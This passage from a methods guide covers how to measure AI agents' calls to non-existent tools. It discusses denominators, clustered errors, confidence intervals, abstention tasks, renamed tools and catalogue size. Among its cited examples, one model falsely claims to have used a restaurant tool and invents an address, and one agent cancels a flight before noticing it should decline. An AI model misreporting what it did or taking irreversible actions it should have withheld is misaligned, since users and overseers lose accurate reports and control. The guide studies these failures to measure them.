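The formula predicts about twice as many affected runs as the researchers found. Part of the gap comes from using the average length for every run. Going from 5 to 10 calls raises the risk of at least one error much more than going from 50 to 55, so a mix of short and long runs has fewer affected runs than the average length suggests. But even with a standard deviation in run length about as large as the mean, about 70% of runs would still be affected if errors were independent, which is more than the researchers found.

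The rest of the gap comes from clustering. Affected runs contained an average of 5.3 hallucinated calls if they failed and 3.1 if they succeeded. This is likely because these agents work reactively, so an agent may try to open the same missing file several times. A model that writes its whole plan in advance has no failed calls to retry, which could mean less clustering. But it can still use the same invented name in several steps, as in plan 3 above.

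Faults in tool schemas, the category closest to hallucinated tool calls, clustered the most. They accounted for 1,220 calls, or 1.0% of the total. If they had occurred independently, 24% of runs would have had at least one, but only 101 runs (2.3%) did, with an average of 12 in each. Estimating the number of affected runs from the call-level rate, assuming independence, would therefore have overestimated it by a factor of ten.

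Clustering can vary a lot between systems. In a later live test, the study's detector checked 3,829 actions in 385 tasks and gave 50 warnings, which fell in 49 different tasks. That is 12.7% of tasks, close to the 12.3% expected if warnings occurred independently. The comparison is loose because it counts automatic warnings instead of human labels and covers only about ten actions per task.

The headline figure of 43.9% depends on the sample, in which four out of five runs had failed. With equal numbers of failed and successful runs, it would be about 39%. Only 14.7% of the hallucinated calls (1.2% of all calls) involved tool schemas or the state of the editor rather than files or Python names, so the other headline figure, 7.9%, is not a rate of invented functions.

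The recovery figures given earlier also cover only part of the data. The researchers traced 1,606 episodes that began with an execution error and had an identifiable target, such as a missing module. They left out calls that the editor rejected, because agents rarely tried those again. Agents recovered in 1,120 episodes, using 39.3 million tokens in total. In the others, they continued for a median of 18 steps without retrying and eventually failed the task.

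The 7.9% comes from human labels, so the detector's errors do not affect it. On failed runs, the detector had a precision of 94.0% and a recall of 72%, which give an F1 score of 0.817, where 1 is the best score. On hallucinated calls from successful runs, its F1 score fell to 0.692, mainly because it missed errors that depended on what happened while the code ran.

### Plans that the checker cannot read

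An unparsed plan has no known number of flagged calls, so the tester has to decide whether it belongs in the denominator. Suppose two systems each write 1,000 plans:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Unparsed plans | 50 | 200 |
| Parsed plans with a flagged call | 38 | 24 |
| Plan-level rate, parsed plans only | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Plan-level rate, all plans | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Usable plans (parsed, with no flagged call) | 912 | 776 |

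B has the lower rate with either denominator, but someone who asks for 1,000 plans gets 136 more usable ones from A. A study can use only parsed plans as the denominator, as Bassamzadeh and Methani did for their office workflows, if it also reports how many plans it excluded.

These figures do not show which system hallucinates less, because some of the unparsed plans probably contain out-of-catalogue calls too. Over all plans, B's rate is between 2.4% (if no unparsed plans contain such calls) and 22.4% (if all do), and A's is between 3.8% and 8.8%. If the same proportion of unparsed plans contain such calls in both systems, B is worse when that proportion exceeds 9.3%. A proportion that high is plausible, because longer plans have more chances both to break the syntax and to include a wrong call.

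Real results can change order in the same way. *AstroAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning for space missions, scores missing or invalid submissions as zero and includes them in the average. In one part of the test, an agent attempted the same five scheduling problems three times. It produced two valid answers on the second attempt, averaging 26.87 points, and three on the third, averaging 33.99. If the averages covered only valid answers, the second attempt would rank higher, with about 67 points compared with 57 for the third.

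Keeping every failure in the denominator also includes failures that the model didn't cause. One of the zeros in that test came from a technical fault before the model had received anything, so it isn't evidence about the model. A tester should repeat such attempts or list them separately from plans that the model wrote badly.

A system can also lower its hallucination rate by writing less. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways of changing a model so that it stops inventing package names, using prompts that had often led to invented names before. One older method, ROME, which edits facts stored in the model's weights, reduced the share of a Llama model's answers with an invented package from 83% to 16%, but the model had almost stopped naming packages. The share of answers with at least one real package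 fell from 82% to 1%, and 43% of the packages it named still did not exist. When the researchers asked the edited model for installation commands, its hallucination rate was 0%, but none of its answers contained a real package.

Plans need a similar companion figure. The record should list plans without any calls separately from unparsed plans and from abstentions, where the model says that the available functions cannot do the task, because an empty plan for a feasible task is a failure, while abstention may be correct.

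### Reading a share of errors as a rate

A share of errors has a denominator that changes with everything else the model gets wrong. Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*, tested 24 models on 1,750 tasks and sorted their tool-selection errors into three types. The shares of invented tools ran from 0% for Gemini 2.0 Pro to 47.16% for GPT-4o. These are four of the models, with their F1 scores for selecting tools (here out of 100):

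| Model | Invented tools | Missing tools | Extra tools | Selection F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.16% | 49.72% | 3.12% | 89.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 21.57% | 73.23% | 5.20% | 53.18 |
| glm-4-9b-chat | 0.98% | 93.90% | 5.12% | 42.09 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0% | 85.64% | 14.36% | 83.86 |

The three percentages in each row add up to 100%, so they show how each model's errors divide between the types. For GPT-4o, 47% of the errors were invented tools, which doesn't mean that it invented a tool in 47% of its calls. It made few errors and had the best selection score of all 24 models. The study makes the percentages easy to misread by describing another model's share of 38.48% as "higher hallucination".

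Zhang and Zhu do not give the number of errors, so nobody can convert the shares into rates, except that a share of zero means a count of zero. For a very rough estimate, one could subtract each F1 score from 100, treat the result as the number of errors, and multiply it by the share. That gives about 5 for GPT-4o, 10 for the Qwen model and 0.6 for glm-4-9b-chat. GPT-4o would then have invented about half as many tools as the Qwen model, even though its share is more than twice as large. The share alone therefore cannot rank the models by how many tools they invented.

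A share can also rise while the model improves. Suppose a model invents 47 tools and makes 50 other errors, so inventions are 48% of its errors. If the developer then removes 40 of the other errors, the share rises to 82%, even though the model still invents 47 tools.

### Intervals and comparisons

A test uses a limited number of tasks, and a different selection would have given a slightly different rate. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. For a rate $r$ based on $k$ independent observations, it is

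$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{k}},$$

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about two standard errors below the rate to two above. The formula is unsuitable for calls, because calls in one plan are not independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how large the mistake can be. In a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was about three times as large once he allowed for questions that shared a passage.

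The schema faults in the *StateMirror* study show the same problem. The 1,220 faults came from only 101 runs. Treating all 120,801 calls as independent gives the 1.0% rate a margin of about 0.06 percentage points either way, but treating runs as the independent units widens it to at least 0.2 points.

A simple solution is the bootstrap, which imitates the drawing of new tasks by sampling from the existing ones. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) faces a similar situation, with labels for individual turns and several turns in each task. It draws whole tasks at random and recalculates the score from all the turns they contain. Applied to calls, with two systems and 300 tasks, the procedure is:

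```
repeat 10,000 times:
    draw 300 tasks from the 300, allowing repeats
    rate_A = flagged calls / all calls, in A's plans for those tasks
    rate_B = flagged calls / all calls, in B's plans for those tasks
    store rate_A - rate_B
interval = the middle 95% of the stored differences
```

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions but makes an exception for more complicated estimates. A call-level rate arguably qualifies because the number of calls varies from plan to plan. Neither the bootstrap nor the standard formulas work well with few tasks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the standard formulas when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points. The bootstrap can only reuse the tasks in the test, and five tasks give a poor picture of the tasks left out.

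The procedure uses the same drawn tasks for both systems. *RRSI* (2026) does this so that differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. The benefit can decide the result. Suppose A and B each write one plan for the same 500 tasks. The checker flags 30 of A's plans (6.0%) and 18 of B's (3.6%), and the flags fall like this:

```
both plans flagged      12 tasks
only A's plan flagged   18 tasks
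only B's plan flagged    6 tasks
neither flagged        464 tasks
```

Treating the two sets of plans as unrelated gives an interval from −0.2 to 5.0 around the difference of 2.4 percentage points, so B's advantage could be chance. The paired calculation uses only the tasks on which the systems differ, and its interval runs from 0.5 to 4.3. By McNemar's exact test, if each of those 24 tasks were equally likely to favor either system, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur about 2% of the time. Readers can't do this calculation when a study publishes the two rates without the results for each task.

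A model can also write different plans for the same task. Sampling several plans per task reduces this noise, but it does not replace adding more tasks. In an example by Miller, where tasks range in difficulty from impossible to certain, two samples per task reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four reduce it by half. Even unlimited samples would reduce it by only two-thirds, because the choice of tasks still adds uncertainty. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are, just to make results steadier, because this can change the rate itself.

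The tester should average the flags across each task's five plans, then bootstrap by drawing whole tasks, because plans for the same task share its wording and tools. Counting a task as affected if any of its five plans has a flagged call would give a much higher rate. For example, if 4% of plans have a flagged call and the plans are independent, 18.5% of tasks would count as affected.

Results can also shift from day to day. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports rerunning an unchanged system on the same customer-service tasks three days later. The success rate was the same, but the interval for the difference ran from about −7 to +7 points. The researchers therefore treat differences of a few points on those tasks as noise.

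Studies that compare many models also need to correct for the number of comparisons. Ten models make 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold, about two of those pairs would appear to differ by chance on average, even if all the models were equally good. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, adjusts the results for the full number of pairs, including any that the researcher doesn't report.

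### When the checker finds nothing

A test may find no out-of-catalogue calls at all. The standard formula then gives a standard error of zero, as if the rate were certain, and a bootstrap does the same because every sample it draws is also free of flags. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be if finding nothing is not to be too surprising. The probability of finding no affected plan among $k$ independent plans is $(1 - P)^k$. Setting this to 5% gives

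$$P \approx \frac{3}{k},$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. If none of 300 plans has a flagged call, the true plan-level rate could still be about 1%. For an assistant that writes 10,000 plans a day, that would be 100 affected plans daily. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, the tester would need 3,000 plans without a single flag.

The rule requires independent plans. If the 300 plans are five samples for each of 60 tasks, the cautious choice is $k = 60$, which raises the limit to 5%. The tester also cannot count the 1,500 calls in those plans as independent observations and claim a call-level limit of 0.2%, since errors tend to cluster within a plan.

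*Bellman Language Models* (2026) applies the rule to conversations with an agent and adds two conditions. The tester has to fix the number of conversations in advance, because the 95% level is only approximate if they check after each one and stop when the result looks good enough. Future tasks also have to resemble the tested ones, so the tester restarts the count from zero if the mix of tasks changes.

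Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug trial records no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to check how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects before drawing any conclusion. For plans, the checker's recall, $R$, measures this thoroughness, and the limit becomes $3/(kR)$. If the checker flags only 72% of affected plans, finding no flags in 300 plans is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.4%.

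## Choosing test tasks that reveal the problem

If a checker finds no out-of-catalogue calls in 300 plans, the tasks may have been too easy. Suppose the office assistant's fifth function were named `calendar.schedule_meeting`. A model that reproduced this name from other software in its training data, without using the tool list, would still get the call right. The checker would record a success, and the tester would not learn that the same model writes the wrong name when the function is called `calendar.create_event`.

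### Why familiar names hide the problem

Qi and colleagues measured how much the name matters. They first removed the tool list from the prompt and asked a model ten times which tool it would call for a given request. The strength of its preference is the share of answers that give the most common name:

$$S = \frac{m}{K},$$

where $K$ is the number of answers (here 10) and $m$ is how many of them give that name. If a model answered `calendar.schedule_meeting` seven times out of ten, $S$ would be 0.7. Over 300 requests, the averages for six models ran from 0.61 to 0.78, so the models usually had a favourite name before they saw any list.

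The researchers then restored the tool list in two versions. In one, the right tool had the name the model preferred. In the other, a tool that did the same job had a different name and a reworded description. With the preferred name, Llama 3.1 8B chose wrongly in about 5% of cases, however strong its preference was. With the different name, its error rate rose from 18.3% in the fifth of requests where its preference was weakest to 79.0% in the fifth where it was strongest. Each fifth contains only about 60 requests, so the individual figures are rough, but all six models showed the same pattern. A test set in which every tool has an obvious name resembles the first version and would give an error rate near 5%.

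*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* reports that renaming tools to suit Llama 3.1 8B reduced its calls to plausible but non-existent tools by 80.0%. Its choices of a wrong tool with a similar function fell by only 24.0%, and its choices of unrelated tools by 18.8%. Familiar names therefore seem to reduce calls to non-existent tools more than they reduce other errors in choosing tools. The effect was much smaller in a test with simulated shop customers, where calls to plausible but non-existent tools fell from 115 to 98. Renaming can be a good fix for a live system, but a tester who renames the tools only for the test will get a rate that does not apply to the live catalogue.

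### Four types of task

A good test set includes tasks that a model cannot get right by guessing a familiar name. Take the request "Book a meeting with Acme's contact for next week". The tester can turn it into four tasks by changing the functions in the prompt:

| Task type | Functions available | Correct response | What the task isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable | All six | A plan that books the meeting | How the model writes names under normal conditions |
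| Needed tool removed | All except `calendar.create_event` | A statement that no function can create the event | Whether the model notices a gap in a useful list |
| Distractors only | `files.search` and `files.read` | A statement that the functions cannot do the task | Whether the model forces a poor fit or invents a better tool |
| Renamed | All six, with `calendar.create_event` renamed `agenda.new_entry` | A plan that uses the new name | Whether the model reads the list or relies on memory |

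Abstaining is correct in the second and third types and an error in the other two. Other benchmarks, including ToolMATH and the Agent Planning Benchmark, also contain tasks that a model cannot complete with the available tools.

A tester who removes a tool has to take it out of the catalogue as well as the visible menu. Otherwise a model that guesses the old name will pass the lookup. The remaining tools must also offer no other way to do the task. For example, removing `crm.get_contact` may not be enough, because the contact's name could be in the contract. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) guarded against this by having a second language model search for a counterexample to each claim that the agent should decline.

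Distractor-only tasks can produce two different faults. In an example from *T-Lens* (Malagnino, Liang and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 4B had to find the area of a triangle but had only a body-mass-index calculator. It called the calculator and entered the triangle's height as a person's height. This was a wrong-tool call, because the function was in the catalogue. If the model had called `triangle.area` instead, the call would have been out-of-catalogue. A study that counts both as failures to abstain cannot show how often the model invents a tool name.

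For a renamed task, the new name should share no important words with the old one, and the description should stay accurate. The tester should also check that the dispatcher no longer accepts the old name. It makes sense to have a few people try the renamed tasks, because if a name misleads careful readers, the model's result is weak evidence of whether it used the list.

### Scoring abstention

A model that always declined would correctly handle every task with a removed tool. Testers can catch this by pairing each such task with its solvable version and counting the pair as correct only if the model gets both right. *AgentAbstain* contains 263 pairs, in which a single change to the request, the tools or the data turns a task that the agent should do into one it should decline. Always acting and always declining both score 0%. A model that ignored the content and acted with probability $p$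 would get a pair right with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%.

The best of the 17 models in that study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and 13 models scored below 50%. Missing tools are only one of the benchmark's eight reasons for declining a task, so these scores also reflect the other seven. Liu and colleagues also found that the ability to decline was largely independent of the ability to complete tasks, so a high success rate on solvable tasks does not show that a model will decline unsolvable ones.

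An abstention also has to come before the plan does any damage. In one failure they describe, an agent cancels a flight and only then notices that the instructions for rebooking contradict each other. They therefore inspect the agent's calls as well as its final message, and fail the agent if it made a change it should have withheld, whatever it says afterwards. The same rule works for plans. With `calendar.create_event` removed, a plan that searches the files and then reports the missing function should pass, but one that emails an invitation before reporting the problem should fail.

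The model also needs a way to decline. If the prompt asks for a list of calls and allows nothing else, the test partly measures how closely the model follows the format. The tester can define a response such as

```json
{"plan": [], "cannot_do": "create a calendar event"}
```

so that the checker can tell an abstention from an empty plan without a second model as judge.

Testing on both kinds of task also shows how many needed calls a model misses when it is made more cautious, which impossible tasks alone can't show. The safeguard tested by Malagnino and colleagues uses a model's internal state to withhold calls that seem uncertain or unsuited to the request. With a target of blocking 5% of needed calls, it blocked 6.3% of them on a public benchmark, along with 56.4% of inappropriate calls. Some of the needed calls contained errors and would have failed anyway. Among needed calls that were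 entirely correct, it blocked 3.6%.

### Missing tools and reasoning models

*The Reasoning Trap*, first published in October 2025 and revised in 2026, tests models only on tasks they should decline. The researchers started with 349 tools from a safety benchmark and had ChatGPT-4o write two requests for each. Reviewers then removed requests that a model could partly answer from its own knowledge, which left 296 tools. In the no-tool setting, the prompt lists no functions, but the request names one, for example by asking the model to use `get_restaurant_address`. In the distractor setting, the request describes a need without naming a function, and the only available tool is irrelevant.

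A second model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the responses. It was instructed to count calls to invented tools, calls to the distractor, and direct answers to the question as hallucinations. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, wrote that it had used the restaurant tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". A checker that extracts tool calls would find none in that sentence. The hallucination rates therefore include more than calls to tools outside the catalogue, and the study does not separate the three faults.

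The researchers compared standard models with versions that write out their reasoning before they answer:

| Model | No tool: standard | No tool: reasoning | Distractor: standard | Distractor: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.8% | 74.3% | 54.7% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.1% | 5.4% | 36.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.1% | 8.8% | 46.6% | 50.7% |
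| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 3.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3 235B (2507) | 3.7% | 6.1% | 23.3% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 10.8% | 17.6% | 33.8% | 42.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 1.0% | 4.4% | 15.5% | 21.3% |

The reasoning version has the higher rate in all 16 comparisons. Some of the differences are tiny. For Qwen3 8B in the no-tool setting, the count rises from 12 tasks to 16, which could easily be chance. The consistent direction is more convincing than any single small difference.

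To find the cause, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Training it to reason and then call tools raised its no-tool rate from 34.8% to 90.2% and its distractor rate from 54.7% to 100%. Training it on mathematics problems without tools also raised both rates. When they trained it to call tools without writing out any reasoning, the rates rose only to 41.4% and 63.6%.

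They conclude that the increase is most closely associated with the reasoning step. That is plausible, but the two versions differ in how much they learned from the training as well as in whether they reason. The reasoning version's score on the training task's validation set rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other version reached only 0.28.

The model trained to reason also improved from 13.6% to 23.5% on an ordinary benchmark of multi-turn tool calls. A tester who used only that benchmark would have reported progress and missed the rise in hallucinations.

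The 90.2% does not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use, because the requests name a function that the assistant does not have. An office worker is very unlikely to do that and is more likely to write "book a meeting". Naming the function also implies that it exists, which makes the prompt hard. The distractor requests are more natural, but the prompt in that setting explains at length how to call functions and never mentions declining. Every model had a higher rate with a distractor than with no tools, but the requests, prompts and available tools all differ between the settings, so the results do not show which difference raised the rate.

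The researchers then tried to reduce these rates in the model they had trained to reason. Telling it to use only the tools in the prompt lowered the no-tool rate from 90.2% to 87.5% and the distractor rate from 100% to 98.9%. They also used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response in each pair it is shown. The favoured response was a statement that the tool was missing or, when the tool was available, a call to it. This training lowered the no-tool rate to 55.8% and the distractor rate to 71.4%, but the score on the tool-use task fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

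Tests of two methods on one model are not enough to support the researchers' general claim that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility". The training method of Xu and colleagues, described earlier, lowered their model's hallucination rate and raised its Reliable Pass Rate. The trade-off may depend on the method, so a study of any fix needs to report results on solvable tasks too.

### Renamed tools and fixes that backfire

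The main experiment by Qi and colleagues, published in October 2026 and revised in December, used only tasks for which a correct tool was available. They took about 1,000 requests from two public benchmarks and prepared six versions of the tools for each request. In the second version, for example, `send_email` became `msg_dispatch` but kept its description. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and four stronger models run without their reasoning modes: GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

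| Change to the tools | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Four stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 19.4% | 3.9–8.6% |
| New name | 50.4% | 47.5% | 19.6–31.4% |
| New description | 31.5% | 29.3% | 9.1–14.6% |
| New parameter names* | 46.1% | 43.4% | 20.2–27.8% |
| New name, description and parameter names* | 59.6% | 56.8% | 28.4–39.1% |
| Similar tools added | 38.0% | 36.0% | 13.6–20.3% |

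The rows with an asterisk also count argument errors, so they are not directly comparable with the others. Without those errors, Llama 3.1 8B's selection error rate was about 26% when only the parameter names changed, close to its original 22.7%, and about 47% with all three changes. The new tool name therefore caused most of the increase in selection errors.

These results show that models often fail to select a renamed tool, but not how often they invent a name, because the selection error rate also includes calls to the wrong available tool. An appendix defines the two cases separately, but none of the tables counts them separately, so anywhere from none to all of the 50.4% could be out-of-catalogue calls.

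The likely error also depends on the other tools listed. In the email example, the only other tool searches for recipes, so a model that misses `msg_dispatch` will probably write something like `send_email`, which is no longer in the catalogue. In another example, `currency_conversion.get_rate` became `fx_historical_lookup`, but `currency_conversion.get_latest_rate` stayed on the list. A model that follows the familiar prefix can choose this real tool, which returns today's rate instead of the rate for the requested date. Read literally, the formula also counts a refusal as a selection error because "no tool" is not on the list, but a refusal in these tasks is a wrong answer and not a hallucinated call.

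The appendices also report results for the 348 RelyToolBench tasks whose tools do not suit the request. Llama 3.1 8B made a call in 41.3% of them and Qwen3.5 9B in 37.4%. Here too, the published figures combine calls to invented tools with calls to irrelevant real ones.

Qi and colleagues then applied five existing methods for reducing hallucination, including those of Xu and colleagues and Patil and colleagues. All five had been trained or adjusted with the original tool names. They lowered the error rate on tools with those names by 5.8 to 10.3 percentage points but raised it on renamed tools by 2.0 to 8.5 points. Averaged over the six versions, the error rate rose by 0.2 to 2.0 points for both models with every method. The increase for one method, PRISMS, was small enough to be due to chance.

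To explain this, the researchers repeated the test without a tool list. After each method, the models gave their preferred names more consistently, and preference strength rose by an average of 0.04 to 0.14. The methods that strengthened the preferences most also raised the average error rate most. So the methods had partly trained the models to use the names they already preferred, which helps only when those names are on the list.

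An experiment on LinSteer, a method that adjusts a model's internal activity while it chooses a tool, provides further support. The researchers removed the part of the adjustment that strengthened existing preferences. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method then lowered the error rate on original names by 4.7 points instead of 7.6, but it improved the average by 0.5 points instead of worsening it by 0.7. The experiment covered only one method and one model, but it is stronger evidence than a correlation.

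The models could have found the right tools from the descriptions. EscapeGuard, the researchers' own method, detects when a model's preference conflicts with the tool list and then makes the model give more weight to the tool definitions. It reduced the error rate on renamed tools from 50.4% to 8.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 47.5% to 7.1% for Qwen3.5 9B.

The claim that the five older methods failed on average depends on giving each version of the tools equal weight. With Llama 3.1 8B, Xu and colleagues' method lowered the error rate by 8.1 points on the original names and raised it by an average of 2.8 points on the other five versions. It would reduce errors overall if more than about 26% of tasks used the original tools, so a product whose tools rarely change could still benefit. Readers can apply their own weights when they have the results for each version.

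### Common and rare functions

Dividing results by how common a function is goes back at least to CloudAPIBench, a 2024 benchmark introduced in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*. It has 622 tasks in Python, each of which requires a call to one of Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. The prompt includes a comment that describes the function and stops just before the call. The researchers counted how often each function appears in a large public collection of code and sorted the functions into three groups. These are the shares of valid calls for two of the models:

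| Model | Over 100 occurrences | 11–100 | 0–10 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% | 66.4% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 88.8% | 57.3% | 24.7% | 53.7% |

GPT-4o failed on about 61% of the rare functions, but a test of only common ones would have shown a failure rate of about 6%. Both models are old and had to recall each function without a tool list, so these percentages do not apply to current models that are given one, but it is still useful to report results for common and rare functions separately.

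In the study, 53% of GPT-4o's failures on rare functions came from calling a non-existent function, 34% from misusing the right function, and 13% from calling a real but wrong function. Since GPT-4o made invalid calls in 61.4% of the rare tasks, it called a non-existent function in about 33% of those tasks.

Results for each group can also show that a fix helps some tasks and harms others. In one experiment, the models received documentation from a search system set to find the right page only half the time. GPT-4o's share of valid calls rose from 38.6% to 47.9% for rare functions but fell from 93.7% to 54.6% for common ones. StarCoder2 3B's overall result improved with the same setup, even though its share of valid calls for common functions fell from 84.4% to 67.3%.

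Counts from public code aren't useful for a company's private functions, so a tester can instead remove the tool list, ask the model for a function's name ten times, and record how often it gives the one in the catalogue. If the model never gives the correct name without the list, the function is a good test of whether the model uses the list.

### A recipe for a test set

A reasonable test set for one assistant might contain 600 tasks. The proportions below are a suggestion, since no standard exists:

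- 300 solvable tasks, with 100 each for functions with common names, rare public names and private names
- 100 of the same requests with the needed tool removed
- 100 with only distractors, including some that closely resemble the missing tool
- 100 with the needed tool renamed

Solvable tasks make up half of the set because hallucinated calls are probably least common in them, and rare errors need a larger sample. Using several versions of each request lets the tester score them in pairs. If possible, the requests should come from records of real use, with personal details removed. Requests that name an absent function belong in a separate group of hard prompts.

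The tester should also keep about a fifth of the functions out of the examples, training data and trial runs used to improve the assistant. Otherwise the assistant may do well only because it has learned those particular names. It also helps to hold back one type of change to the tools, because training on one type may not help with others. Qi and colleagues tested RoTTuning, which trains a model on altered tool and parameter names. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B's error rate on renamed tools from 50.4% to 35.3%. But the rate rose from 31.5% to 35.2% when the descriptions changed instead, and from 38.0% to 43.1% when similar tools were added to the list.

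The report should give a separate row for each type of task. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| Task type | Tasks | Plans with an out-of-catalogue call | Plans with a wrong-tool call | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable, common names | 100 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Solvable, rare names | 100 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Solvable, private names | 100 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Needed tool removed | 100 | 24 | 11 | 60 |
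| Distractors only | 100 | 15 | 30 | 52 |
| Renamed | 100 | 18 | 14 | 5 |

Over all 600 tasks, 67 plans contain an out-of-catalogue call, or 11.2%. That figure depends on the tester's choice of proportions and would change if the set contained more impossible tasks. An estimate for ordinary use needs weights from the assistant's records. Suppose 95% of real requests are solvable, divided equally between the three groups of names, and the other 5% need a function that the catalogue lacks. The estimated rate is then

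$$0.95 \times \frac{10}{300} + 0.05 \times \frac{24}{100} \approx 4.4\%.$$

This calculation excludes the renamed tasks. They matter when the developers plan to rename their tools, because the 18% in that row is a rough forecast of how often plans will call a function that no longer exists.

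## Measuring the effect of catalogue size

If the firm connects its office assistant to the accounting, travel and personnel systems, and the catalogue grows from 6 functions to 600, the developers will want to know whether the model invents more function names. Published experiments on the number of tools rarely measure this. Most count failed tasks or wrong-tool calls, and a model can fail a task without writing a name that is missing from the catalogue.

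### Catalogue size and menu size

Developers who expand a tool catalogue from six functions to 600 could put all 600 definitions in the prompt, so that the menu visible to the model also grows a hundredfold. Or they could have a search component pick ten functions for each request, so that the menu grows only from six to ten. The two setups can give different results, so a study has to report the size of both the catalogue and the menu.

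Real systems often give the agent only a few tools directly, even when the catalogue is large. *EarthVerse* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on natural disasters, gives agents six general tools, such as reading a file or running Python, while the registry behind them holds 170 reusable operations. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested a "code mode" in which the agent starts with one function that searches the catalogue and one that runs a script, whether the catalogue holds 42 tools or 2,000.

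Enlarging the catalogue cannot change what the model writes if the menu stays the same, because the prompt is identical. It can still change which functions a search component picks and which names the checker accepts.

### How size could affect each kind of error

A larger catalogue usually has more functions with similar names. In the six-function catalogue, only one name begins with `calendar.create_`. A larger one might contain `calendar.create_event`, `calendar.create_reminder` and `calendar.create_room_booking`, and a model that has written `calendar.create_` could continue to any of them. The most likely mistake is a wrong-tool call, since all three functions exist. But the model might also combine parts of two names into `calendar.create_booking`, which would be an out-of-catalogue call.

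A larger catalogue also makes the prompt longer. The model may overlook a definition and use a function name from its training data instead. It may also use more of its output to compare functions. If the developer has limited the length of a reply, the reply can then end before the first call, and the task fails without a hallucinated call.

In a large catalogue, a search component is more likely to miss the function that a task needs. The model then lacks that function, as it does in tests where the tester has removed the needed tool, and many models write a plan anyway. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes such tests. GPT-5 declined 75% of these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 16%, and a small Qwen model declined 2%. The figures do not show how many of the other plans contained an invented function and how many used a poor substitute.

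A larger catalogue can also help, because an extra function may offer another way to do the task. In *TOOLMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the intended tools from mathematics problems and left only unrelated ones. Asked to add multiples of two complex numbers, a Qwen model treated each number as a two-dimensional vector and got the right answer with `add_vectors_2d`. A scorer that counted every use of an unrelated tool as a mistake would have marked this call wrong.

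### Why the flagged rate can fall as the catalogue grows

A checker flags a name only if it is missing from the catalogue, and a larger catalogue has fewer names missing. Suppose a model writes 1,000 calls and guesses the function name in 100 of them without using the list. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| | Small catalogue | Large catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1,000 | 1,000 |
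| Guessed names | 100 | 100 |
| Guesses that match a real function | 2 | 25 |
| Out-of-catalogue calls | 98 (9.8%) | 75 (7.5%) |

The flagged rate falls by almost a quarter, although the model guesses exactly as often as before. If $g$ is the share of calls with a guessed name and $c$ is the share of guesses that match a real function by coincidence, the flagged rate is

$$r = g(1 - c).$$

If the larger catalogue contains every name in the smaller one, $c$ cannot fall for the same guesses. The effect can hide a real decline in the model's behaviour. If the model guessed 120 names with the large catalogue instead of 100, and a quarter of them still matched, the rate would be 9.0%. A study would report this as an improvement over 9.8%, even though the model had become worse at using the list.

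Coincidences are probably more common than they would be for random strings, because models tend to guess ordinary names and tool developers tend to choose them. In Microsoft's survey, for example, 32 servers had a tool called `search`.

An invented call doesn't always work when its name coincides with a real one. The travel system might have its own `calendar.schedule_meeting`, which reserves a room and requires a room number. The invented call in the Acme plan would then pass the name lookup but fail later because it lacked a required argument. If the function happened to accept the arguments, it would book a room that nobody wanted. Either way, the tester would have to record the error as something other than an out-of-catalogue call.

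When the prompt has not changed, the tester can measure the effect by checking the same plans against both catalogues. Any difference in the number of flags then comes from guessed names that happen to match a tool in only one catalogue. In the example, 23 of the 98 flagged calls would pass the check against the second catalogue. Comparing each name with the menu, as described earlier, also finds these guesses.

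If the menu is the whole catalogue, the tester can't tell from either check whether the model read a name or guessed it. The tester can still estimate $c$ by asking the model for function names without a list in the prompt, as in the tests of familiar names described earlier, and counting how many of its answers are in each catalogue.

### An effect of menu size that came mostly from an output limit

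Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ToolBottleneckBench*, varied the catalogue and the menu in separate experiments. They wrote 36 groups of tasks about fictional accounting, email, file and calendar records, and ran them on 21 configurations, each a combination of model, provider and settings. In the menu experiment, they showed the model 8, 32 or 128 functions, always including the ones the task needed. The added functions were near copies that differed in workspace, region or collection. The researchers called these added functions 13,158 times and never got a record back, so choosing one could not help.

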